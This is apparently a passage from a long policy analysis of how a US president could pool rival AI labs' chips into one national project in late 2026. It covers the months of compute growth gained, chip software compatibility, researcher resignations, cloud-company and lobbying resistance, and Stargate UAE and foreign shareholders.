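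### What the extra compute is worth in time

A growing lab would eventually get the extra compute anyway, so the benefit of pooling is getting it sooner. Suppose a lab's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and pooling immediately multiplies it by *k*. Without pooling, the lab would have *g^t* times its original compute after *t* years. It would therefore reach the pooled level when *g^t* = *k*, which gives:

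*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*)

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. With *k* = 2.5 and *g* = 4:

*t* = 0.916 / 1.386 = 0.66 years, or about eight months

The growth rate could be somewhat higher or lower. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Chips have delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so Anthropic's compute could be growing fivefold a year. However, rental prices rose about 30% early in 2026, which may have cancelled out that improvement for labs that rent chips.

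| What the leader gains | Multiple (*k*) | Months gained if *g* = 3 | If *g* = 4 | If *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI absorbs Anthropic | 1.7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Its compute doubles | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| The transfer in *AI 2027* | 2.5 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| All five labs' compute | 3.5 | 14 | 11 | 9 |

Pooling helps less when compute is growing faster, because the leader would soon buy as much anyway. The advantage would also shrink over time, because part of OpenAI's growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips, which gets harder once it has its rivals' chips. If its growth then fell from fourfold to the world's threefold, it would lose the whole advantage in a little over three years. This would hardly affect a five-month crash programme, but it weakens the case for a permanent merger.

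These are months of compute growth, so superintelligence wouldn't necessarily arrive that many months earlier. If progress depended mainly on new ideas, the extra chips would help less. In *AI 2027* they help a lot, because by mid-2027 the leading lab has hundreds of thousands of AIs doing research and too few chips to run all their experiments.

### Chips that need different software

A lab that receives a rival's Nvidia chips can start using them fairly quickly if it already uses Nvidia. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it. By late that year it needed only weeks. A lab can also take over an existing data centre. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user. But SpaceX rented it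 out willingly, and Anthropic already ran its models on Nvidia chips.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are harder for an outsider to use than Nvidia's. Programmers usually write for Nvidia's chips with a system called CUDA, while TPUs and Trainium have their own compilers, the programs that turn code into instructions for a chip. Much of the code that describes a model can move between chips, but engineers tune the code that makes it run fast to each chip's memory and connections, so that code often can't be moved. A lab that switched chips without redoing the tuning would waste much of the new chips' capacity.

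Mistakes can also be hard to find. In August and September 2025, Claude intermittently gave worse answers. Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs, two of them on its TPU servers, and took several weeks to find and fix them. Anthropic had chosen to use TPUs and knew them well, which would not be true of a lab that received a million of them in an emergency.

A government could avoid much of this difficulty by moving the Nvidia chips first. Meta's lab and SpaceX probably had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's and DeepMind's Nvidia chips might bring the total to around 1.7 million. With these chips, OpenAI could have doubled its compute without learning a new system, for a gain of six months rather than eight.

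Anthropic would be the easiest recipient, since it already uses all three kinds of chip. That could be awkward for a president who had chosen OpenAI as the national champion or had recently called Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### One training run or many small jobs

Pooled chips would still be spread across many sites. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic is among the largest, and at the end of 2025 it held only about 40% of Anthropic's compute. To train one very large model on all the pooled chips, the combined lab would have to make distant data centres work as a single machine.

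In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data, and then all of them combine their results into one update to the model, perhaps every few seconds. If the model has a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, an update is about two terabytes. Sending it once over a one-terabit-per-second link between two sites takes 16 seconds, during which many of the chips could be idle. The network inside a data centre is much faster. Each H100 typically has its own 400-gigabit-per-second connection, so 100,000 of them have a combined 40,000 terabits per second.

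Companies have trained models across several sites, but under easier conditions than a forced merger would offer. Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model in more than one data centre in 2023, over a network it had built. Rival companies' data centres would rarely have such links, and laying new fibre can take many months.

Another method is to let each site train separately and combine the results less often. Google DeepMind tested this in 2023 with a technique called DiLoCo. Eight groups of chips exchanged 500 times less data than in ordinary training and produced equally good models, but the largest model had only 400 million parameters. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the technique to train a 10-billion-parameter model on three continents. Its chips were busy 83% of the time, compared with 96% when all were in the United States. The result is encouraging,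 but the project used at most 112 H100s, and the merged lab would have millions.

Most of the work in *AI 2027* doesn't need such a network. A copy of an AI model runs on a small group of chips and exchanges little more than text with copies elsewhere. A small experiment can also stay in one building and send back only its results. Dean expected a leading lab in late 2027 to divide its compute roughly like this:

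| Use | Share of compute | How easily distant sites can share it |
|---|---|---|
| Research experiments | 35% | Easily, if each experiment fits on one site |
| Generating training data | 22% | Easily |
| Training | 20% | With difficulty for a single large run |
| Serving customers | 13% | Easily |
| Running AI researchers | 6% | Easily |
| Monitoring AI systems | 4% | Easily |

The lab could also run experiments and AI researchers on its rivals' chips and keep its own best-connected data centres for training. If its total compute had grown 2.5-fold and training used a fifth of the new total, training would need only half of the lab's original compute, so it would fit on chips the lab already had. Slow links between sites would become a serious problem only if the next advance required a single training run too large for those data centres.

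Dean expected no such run in 2027. He thought training would consist almost entirely of improving a model trained the year before, much of it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Many sites can generate the attempts independently. If companies instead keep making progress with ever larger initial training runs, pooling will be worth less than the formula implies.

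Using more sites also creates a security problem, because every data centre that runs the model needs a copy of its weights. In *AI 2027*, Chinese officials leave chips at poorly protected sites out of the national project because they fear American cyberattacks. An American president would also have to leave such sites out or spend time securing them.

The closest public example of moving a frontier model into a secure government site was slow, taking about seven months. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the laboratory announced the launch in late August. Venado already had Nvidia chips, so security and approvals probably took up much of that time. In a letter to congressional leaders, OpenAI's policy chief Lehane (2026) cited Los Alamos to argue for building government compute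 in advance, because models improve within months and "fielding new compute takes much longer."

### Chips that already have customers

The rival labs use many of their chips to answer customers' questions. OpenAI used about half of its compute this way in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that $2.7 billion of Anthropic's $6.8 billion compute bill that year went to the same use.

OpenAI could gain a lot of research compute from its rivals' chips even if it kept their products online. Suppose it used half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 0.87 million, for research and training. If it then received another 1.74 million and had to keep half of them serving the rivals' customers, its research compute would double. If it shut down the rivals' products, its research compute would triple, but it would lose revenue that could help pay for the chips.

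The labs may not control all of the chips that run their models, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the models through their own cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic could change by 10–25% depending on how it counts those chips. An order to the lab alone might not free those chips for research.

Few spare chips would be available to replace the ones the government took. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. The White House had already asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, partly because it worried that the company lacked the compute to serve both them and the government, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

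### Researchers who can resign

The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, doubts that a government could seize what makes such a lab successful. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* argues that a lab's most valuable part is its tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of its staff. Experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody understands. Researchers remember what failed, which results to distrust and whom to ask. A government could order a lab to hand over its code, but much of that knowledge would stay in people's heads.

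He imagines officials forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards. In this scenario, employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and managers have to reorganise their teams. Investors become nervous and the lab needs a government rescue, which brings security clearances and more paperwork. Officials end up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

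This is a thought experiment, and the speed of the collapse is a guess, but evidence supports parts of it. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and jhallard notes that by early 2026 Meta still hadn't caught up with the top labs. Even a friendly merger takes time. DeepMind and Google Brain released Gemini, their first big joint model, about eight months after Google combined them in 2023, though they already had the same owner and used the same kind of chip.

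Researchers can also leave easily. California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872, so a researcher there can quit and immediately join a competitor. Trade secret law forbids researchers from taking files, but they can still use their experience. Congress could override the state's rule, but a clause that keeps researchers from working for a rival can't make them do good work for the government.

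In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft. The threat helped to bring him back as chief executive. A president who tried to put OpenAI under new management might also face a threat by employees to leave.

But a merger of every lab would weaken that threat. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered them jobs and had chips for them to use. If the government had already moved the rivals' compute to one project, a researcher who resigned would have few other places to do frontier research. Jeff Dean and three other prominent researchers founded a new lab, Discovery Loop, in August 2026. According to FutureSearch, reports indicated that Google would supply the lab's compute for at least the first year. In a national emergency, the government could stop a cloud company from supplying compute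 to a new lab.

Some researchers would still leave. Many are already rich, and jhallard points out that the most important ones tend to have the least financial need to stay. Others would join the project out of patriotism, curiosity or fear of China. A commenter on *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* expects the rival labs' researchers to end up working on OpenBrain's projects. That is plausible for people who object mainly to losing the race, but less so for those who chose their lab for its views on safety or military work.

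Foreign researchers might be unable to join a merged lab if its work were classified, because non-citizens generally can't get a security clearance. The government can give them limited access to some classified information, but not to anything top secret. The think tank MacroPolo found that, among top-tier AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become American citizens.

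In *AI 2027*, most OpenBrain employees get their security clearances within two months, but real top-secret clearances took roughly eight months on average in 2025. The government could speed them up or allow interim access, but it would have to check thousands of people while guarding against spies. DeepMind would pose a further problem because many of its staff are based in London and are not American.

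### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the labs' code, so a mass resignation would do less damage than in 2023. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. These agents could also help with a merger by translating software from one kind of chip to another and reading a rival's code. Because they work from written instructions and leave records, some of the know-how that only staff once had is probably now in a lab's files.

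But writing code is only part of research. People still choose many of the problems, judge surprising results and decide which experiments get scarce chips. In the scenario *AI 2027*, human researchers no longer write any code by June 2027, yet removing them would slow research by half. By September they can barely follow what the AIs are doing. By the merger in November, the company relies on a safer, weaker model, so its staff might matter more again.

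That estimate gives a rough way to discount the benefit of pooling. Suppose OpenAI doubles its compute with its rivals' Nvidia chips, which gains it six months of compute growth, but resignations and reorganisation halve the pace of research for five months, which loses two and a half months of progress. If a month of research is worth about as much as a month of compute growth, which is a crude assumption, the net gain is three and a half months. If the disruption lasted a year, there would be no net gain.

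A gain of three and a half months could still be decisive in the *AI 2027* scenario, where the Chinese lab is only two months behind. It would be a small gain for the effort if the American lead were already a year, or if the government had to spend several months in court before getting the chips.

Jhallard accepts that automation could eventually undermine his argument. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one that depends on 15 executives and many AI agents would be much more like an ordinary defense contractor. The government could gain control by waiting until the staff had lost their leverage. But if the remaining human work disappeared only a few months before superintelligence, a government that waited for that moment would have little time to combine the labs' chips.

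## The cloud companies' power to resist

An order to pool the labs' chips would go largely to the big cloud companies. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used nearly two-thirds of the compute available to OpenAI's main rivals, mostly in data centres that Google and Amazon run. The cloud companies have more money and lobbyists than the independent labs, and the government depends on their services. But in 2025 and 2026 the companies often gave President Trump what he wanted.

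### Two weeks to get a tenth of Intel

In August 2025, Trump called for the resignation of Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel. About two weeks later, Intel agreed to let the government become one of its largest shareholders. Trump said Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion, as Michigan Public reported in *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025).

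The government paid for its stake in Intel with money it had already awarded to the company. Intel needed that money, which gave Trump bargaining power. Intel announced that it would issue 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips.

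He got very little control. The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% of the company only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. The deal has done extremely well as an investment. The stake was worth about $36 billion by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026).

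Intel gave in quickly and didn't sue, which suggests that other large companies may not resist either. But Intel gave up shares and kept its factories, customers and managers. A pooling order would take away the computing power that cloud companies sell, so they would have more reason to resist than Intel did.

### The proposed stakes in AI companies

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take "pieces" of the big AI companies so that the public could share in their success. He claimed he had spoken to all of them and had a meeting scheduled. Company leaders learned about the meeting from his remarks, according to three people quoted in NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. Four days later, the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reported that nobody had scheduled one.

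The idea seems to have come from OpenAI. In early 2025, Sam Altman had suggested giving the government shares, and he had raised it again with officials in the weeks before Trump spoke. Anthropic hadn't discussed it. Trump's advisers hadn't settled what to do with the shares. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the proposal, and some Republican senators were sceptical.

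In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered 5% of itself, then worth about $42.6 billion. Tom's Hardware reported that Altman wanted every leading American lab to give the same share, and that the offer emerged days after Washington delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An unnamed source denied that Anthropic and the administration had discussed a stake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*.

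The labs had no unpaid grants for officials to convert into shares, so a deal would probably need an act of Congress (Axios, *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). In late September, Trump ruled out nationalizing the labs but said of taking stakes, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). By early December, six months after he first raised the idea in public, no frontier lab had given the government any shares.

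The companies that disliked the proposal barely had to fight it. They avoided the subject and waited for Trump to lose interest. That works against a request because nothing happens until a company signs, but a company can't simply ignore a DPA order.

### Briefs for Anthropic

Technology companies and trade groups publicly objected when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Before Anthropic sued, groups representing Google and Apple urged Trump to reconsider, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026). The day after Anthropic filed its California lawsuit, Microsoft (2026) submitted a brief asking the judge to suspend the designation.

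Microsoft had built Claude into products that it sold to the military. The Pentagon had six months to remove Anthropic's technology, but its contractors didn't get that period, so Microsoft faced the immediate cost of finding and replacing it. Microsoft argued that the disruption could hamper American forces, and that a pause would let the two sides negotiate. It also agreed with Anthropic that AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance or start a war by itself.

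Much of the industry preferred to act through trade associations. Four of them jointly filed TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit. They argued that the Pentagon had turned a contract dispute into a national security finding without following the procedure Congress required. If it could do that, they said, technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reports that more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, also filed a brief.

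The California judge suspended one designation on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the associations' brief didn't persuade the D.C. Circuit to strike down the other. Hyperscalers would probably do better fighting a pooling order than they did supporting Anthropic, because they could sue in their own names and show the judge which hospitals, banks and other customers were about to lose service. A judge must consider that kind of harm when deciding whether to suspend an order, though officials' warnings about China might outweigh it.

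Filing a brief also carried fairly little risk. Microsoft was protecting its own products, and it asked for a delay rather than accusing the Pentagon of breaking the law. The brief is good evidence that a large cloud company will go to court when an order disrupts its business, but weaker evidence that it would do so to help a competitor.

### Lobbyists, donors and friends in office

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Amazon about $18 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political action committee that can raise unlimited sums, collected $125 million in 2025 from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. These sums are large for politics but small compared with spending on AI.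 At $2.74 an hour per chip, $125 million would rent a million H100s for less than two days.

Much of the industry has used its influence to seek federal preemption, a national law that would override the states' AI laws. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump responded in December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. The companies also disagreed among themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and campaigns against Leading the Future's position.

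Those defeats came when the industry needed Congress to pass something. Blocking a bill is easier, so lobbyists would have a better chance of stopping one that let the president seize data centres. They would find it much harder to reverse an order he had already issued under the DPA, since he could veto any bill that cancelled it. Their best opportunity might be before any such order, when the DPA comes up for renewal. Congress keeps renewing it for short periods, and each time the hyperscalers could ask for a clause that excludes computing power from the allocation provision.

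Personal access to the president has sometimes worked faster than money. In May 2026, Trump was about to sign an order creating a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, phoned him to object. Kahn's (2026) *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* reports that Trump postponed the signing while executives were already travelling to the ceremony. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the order.

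But the victory lasted only about two weeks. Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review process in early June, and by August Meta was among the companies reviewing a draft of the government's vetting framework, according to Fortune (2026). Officials who come from the tech industry don't always protect it either. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic.

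### What the government and the markets depend on

Since 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Intelligence agencies have a separate contract with the same four companies and IBM. No federal agency could quickly move all of this work to its own data centres.

This dependence gives the companies limited leverage. A company that cut off the military would lose the business, provoke Congress and invite a priority order compelling it to resume service. Much of the government's sensitive work also runs in data centres separate from the commercial ones, so officials could take commercial chips without switching off their own systems. The dependence would matter more in negotiations, because Pentagon officials who need the companies every day would have reason to argue for renting chips rather than taking them.

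Investors could put pressure on a president without any company organising it. At the end of 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta made up roughly a quarter of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. An order that took chips from Google and Meta might therefore hurt millions of retirement accounts. Trump has backed down after a market fall before. He announced sweeping tariffs on April 2, 2025, the S&P 500 fell about 12% in four trading days, and on April 9 he suspended most of the tariffs for 90 days. He might hold out longer in an emergency.

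The companies' most practical source of power is the engineers who run the sites. A data centre needs people who understand its cooling, its networks and the software that assigns jobs to chips, and who hold the credentials to change them. These engineers could slow a transfer without sabotaging anything, by asking for written instructions at every step, following every safety procedure and declining to suggest shortcuts.

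Their employers could overrule them, though. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract expire. But when employees held sit-ins in April 2024 against a cloud contract with Israel, Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. Staff resistance would probably be a serious obstacle only if management quietly approved of it.

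### Why they might give in

Large technology companies have a poor recent record of standing up to Trump. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Meta and Google's YouTube together paid almost $50 million to settle lawsuits over suspending Trump's accounts. The Irish Times' *Big Tech bosses court favour with Trumps at White House dinner* (2025) described the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Apple lining up to support one of the first lady's initiatives.

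The cloud companies have a lot to lose from a quarrel with the government. Data centres need permits and power connections, chips need export licences, and many foreign governments want American approval before they buy American AI. In November 2026, the administration was planning to name Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among more than two dozen "national champions" whose foreign sales it would support, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026). A former Trump aide told the Washington Examiner that AI executives have to "play ball or he can just turn off the money."

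When the government singles out one company, its competitors can profit. On the night of February 27, hours after Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, even though its chief executive, Altman, publicly opposed the label.

The public would be unlikely to support the cloud companies. TIME cited a poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centres. Erickson and Hunnicutt (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which half of respondents feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. In a survey of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

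None of these polls asked about giving one company's chips to another. People who want officials to block dangerous models may not want them to build a more powerful one faster, and people who dislike data centres could easily dislike a crash programme that uses them. Opposition could also come from Trump's side. Sacks warned that nationalizing AI would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion", and R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues on free-market grounds against even partial government ownership.

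### Who would gain from a pooling order

Suppose the president ordered the other labs' chips to OpenAI and paid market rent for them. Judging by the contracts and shareholdings described earlier, the main companies would probably react like this:

| Company | Main gain | Main loss | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its rivals' chips | Some independence from the government | Support |
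| Oracle | A more secure tenant | Little, unless the order took other customers' chips | Support |
| Microsoft | A more valuable stake in OpenAI | Chips for its own AI products and other customers | Bargain |
| Amazon | Guaranteed rent, and growth in its OpenAI investment | Anthropic's business and much of its Anthropic investment | Bargain, or sue over the terms |
| SpaceX | Rent for its chips | Its own lab's position | Bargain or sue |
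| Google | Rent for its chips | DeepMind's compute, and much of its Anthropic investment | Sue |
| Meta | Rent for its chips | Its lab's compute and perhaps its advertising systems | Sue |

The cloud companies would find it hard to stay united against the order. Microsoft, for example, originally held 27% of OpenAI, a stake that would be worth about $340 billion at OpenAI's November valuation, though later fundraising has probably reduced the percentage. If the order made OpenAI the only American company able to build superintelligence, that stake could gain more value than Microsoft would lose by turning away cloud customers.

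The president's choice of lab would affect which cloud companies resisted. If he chose Anthropic, Amazon and Google would own large stakes in the favoured lab, and Google might accept losing some of DeepMind's chips. OpenAI would become the most determined opponent, and Microsoft and Oracle would worry about their largest AI customer.

Antitrust law would limit how those companies could fight together. Competitors may jointly lobby officials or bring a genuine lawsuit, because courts protect the right to petition the government. Agreeing to withhold their services would be much riskier. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers in Washington, D.C., had broken antitrust law by jointly refusing court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. Cloud companies that jointly refused to rent chips to the government until it improved its terms would look very similar.

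A president who wanted to keep the companies from uniting against him would pay market rent, set an end date and leave advertising systems and government clouds alone. Oracle would then have little reason to fight, Microsoft and Amazon would mostly argue about terms, and Google and Meta would be left to sue on their own. If he took the chips without payment or a time limit, even Microsoft would have to worry that its data centres could be next.

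## Stargate UAE and foreign investors

American companies also use chips abroad, where a president has less authority, and foreign governments own shares in the frontier labs. Both problems arise in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building a data centre there for OpenAI, and the Emirati state fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX.

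### Who controls the Abu Dhabi site

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the project in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would lead a consortium with American partners and build a 5-gigawatt campus under an agreement between the two governments. Stargate UAE is the campus's first gigawatt, about half of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

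No chips are known to be running at Stargate UAE yet. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on December 8 that two buildings, which will supply the first 200 megawatts, were complete. G42's subsidiary Khazna is only now starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the site will reach a full gigawatt around January 2028.

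The rest of the campus may be quite different from the original plan. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that officials would probably spread the later data centres around the country and were considering putting some underground.

| Part of the project | Who controls it | What Washington can use |
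|---|---|---|
| Land, power and police | The UAE (the partners do not appear to have named the landowner) | Diplomacy |
| Buildings | G42, through Khazna | Pressure on G42 |
| Chips | Probably G42 | Export licences |
| Daily operation | OpenAI and Oracle, under the 2025 plan | Orders to American companies |
| Model weights | OpenAI | Orders to an American company |

In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department's export bureau monitors compliance, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). The Edge Singapore reported that the wider agreement includes terms to keep the technology from foreign adversaries, but officials have not published the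 detailed conditions. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres. None of the published terms lets the US government reassign the chips.

The licence covers only part of what the first two buildings need. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists an Australian site where 18,400 GB300s provide 46,488 H100-equivalents. At that rate, G42's licence allows:

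35,000 × 46,488 / 18,400 = about 88,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI expects the two buildings to hold 253,000, so G42 or Oracle would need licences for the other two-thirds. The US government may already have granted some of these licences without announcing them.

### Orders to Oracle, OpenAI and G42

If the president chose OpenAI as the national champion, he would hardly need an order, because Stargate UAE is already meant for OpenAI. If he chose another lab, he would have to force OpenAI to give up the capacity and Oracle to run the other lab's work there.

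Oracle could argue that the DPA doesn't apply. Courts presume that a federal statute covers only conduct inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In 1991 the Supreme Court used this presumption to rule that a civil rights law did not protect an American working for an American company in Saudi Arabia. The government would answer that it was giving orders to managers in the United States, who could reassign the chips from their offices. This answer is fairly good, and international law also lets a country regulate its own companies abroad.

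But even a valid order might not be enough. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a government with a legal claim over a data centre doesn't necessarily control it. If G42 sued Oracle in Abu Dhabi for breach of contract, the judge would not have to apply the DPA's protection for companies that obey orders.

The president has even less power over G42 itself, because it is a foreign company that owns its chips in its own country. He could threaten its American assets or its future supplies, but he couldn't expect an Emirati court to enforce a DPA order.

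A 1982 dispute suggests what might happen if the UAE objected. That June, President Reagan forbade the foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Dresser Industries, a Texas company, told its French subsidiary to stop work. The French government ordered the subsidiary to deliver anyway, and it shipped three compressors in August. The United States cut the subsidiary off from American technology, but Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November. Because an American company owned the subsidiary, he had more legal leverage over it than a president would have over G42.

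Without going to court, the UAE could also cut the power, station guards at the doors or tell G42's staff to disconnect Oracle. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that a host country may gain leverage over American decisions that would be hard to undo, and could use that leverage in a crisis.

### What Washington could withhold

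The Commerce Department can suspend or revoke an export licence without notice. That would stop future shipments but wouldn't bring back chips that had already arrived. The threat is still serious because the UAE has buildings for only 200 megawatts of the 5 gigawatts it wants. If it refused a US request about that first part of the project, it would risk losing the remaining 96%.

The threat would be weaker in the superintelligence scenarios. If both governments expected superintelligence within five months, the UAE would value chips due in 2028 much less than a share in whatever the existing chips were about to produce.

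Withholding spare parts and software updates would also work slowly. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, if every fault had required a new chip, about 9% of the chips would have needed replacing in a year. A site with no spares could therefore keep most of its capacity for a long time, though it would gradually become less secure without updates.

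OpenAI could act much faster by withdrawing its models from the site. That would keep the Emiratis from getting its best technology, but it wouldn't let the US government use the chips.

The alliance with the UAE probably gives the president his best chance of getting to use the data centre. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and the UAE has good reason to want American air defences after the Iranian attacks. He could offer protection, more chips or access to the finished AI in return. The UAE might well accept, but it would have bargaining power, because it has something to sell and the United States also needs the base.

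### How much compute is abroad

Nobody seems to have published a count of American companies' AI chips abroad. Epoch AI tracks who owns the world's chips but not where they are, so an estimate has to combine several sources.

From customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves 18% for everywhere else. Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value, or 56% among projects with reported AI uses. Applying those percentages to the remaining 18% gives:

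18% × 48–56% = about 9–10% of world compute

If American companies also operate nearly all the compute in the United States, about 11% or 12% of their total is abroad. This figure is rough because the data centre survey ended in 2024, included planned projects and could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. The upper limit is roughly 20%, which would be the share if American companies operated everything outside the United States and China.

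American data centre operators are common across Europe, the Americas and parts of the Middle East, but the foreign sites that frontier labs might use are mostly small by American standards. CoreWeave has about 51,000 H100-equivalents in Norway, which Epoch AI speculates are used by OpenAI. Epoch AI tracks two large sites in Malaysia, but the five largest AI data centres that it knows of are all in the United States. Of those five, the one with the least computing power has about 15 times as much as the Norwegian site.

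Stargate UAE will be bigger than the Norwegian site but still a small part of OpenAI's total compute. Its first 253,000 H100-equivalents would equal 15% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute has quadrupled again this year, that share would be less than 4%.

A president could therefore leave every foreign site alone and lose little. The transfer in *AI 2027* takes about 60% of the rivals' compute, all of which could come from chips in the United States. If he took everything the other four labs had except the 12% abroad, OpenAI would gain about 10 months of compute growth instead of about 11.

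The share abroad has probably been shrinking, since 78% of new compute went to the United States in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. But it could grow, because companies and governments have announced almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. The compute forecast for the *Europe 2031* scenario puts countries outside the United States, China and Europe at about 11% of world compute by the end of the decade. If a president waited until then, more of the compute he wanted might be out of his reach.

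### Foreign shareholders and their treaties

The table lists some of the main foreign investors, based on investments that they or the labs have announced. Some may have sold shares since. SpaceX's investors mostly got their shares through xAI.

| Investor | Home country | Lab | Disclosed size | Can it bring its own treaty claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Japan | OpenAI | About 13%, expected after the February 2026 investment | No |
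| MGX | UAE | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX | Not disclosed | No |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic, SpaceX | Not disclosed | No |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | SpaceX | $3 billion invested | No |
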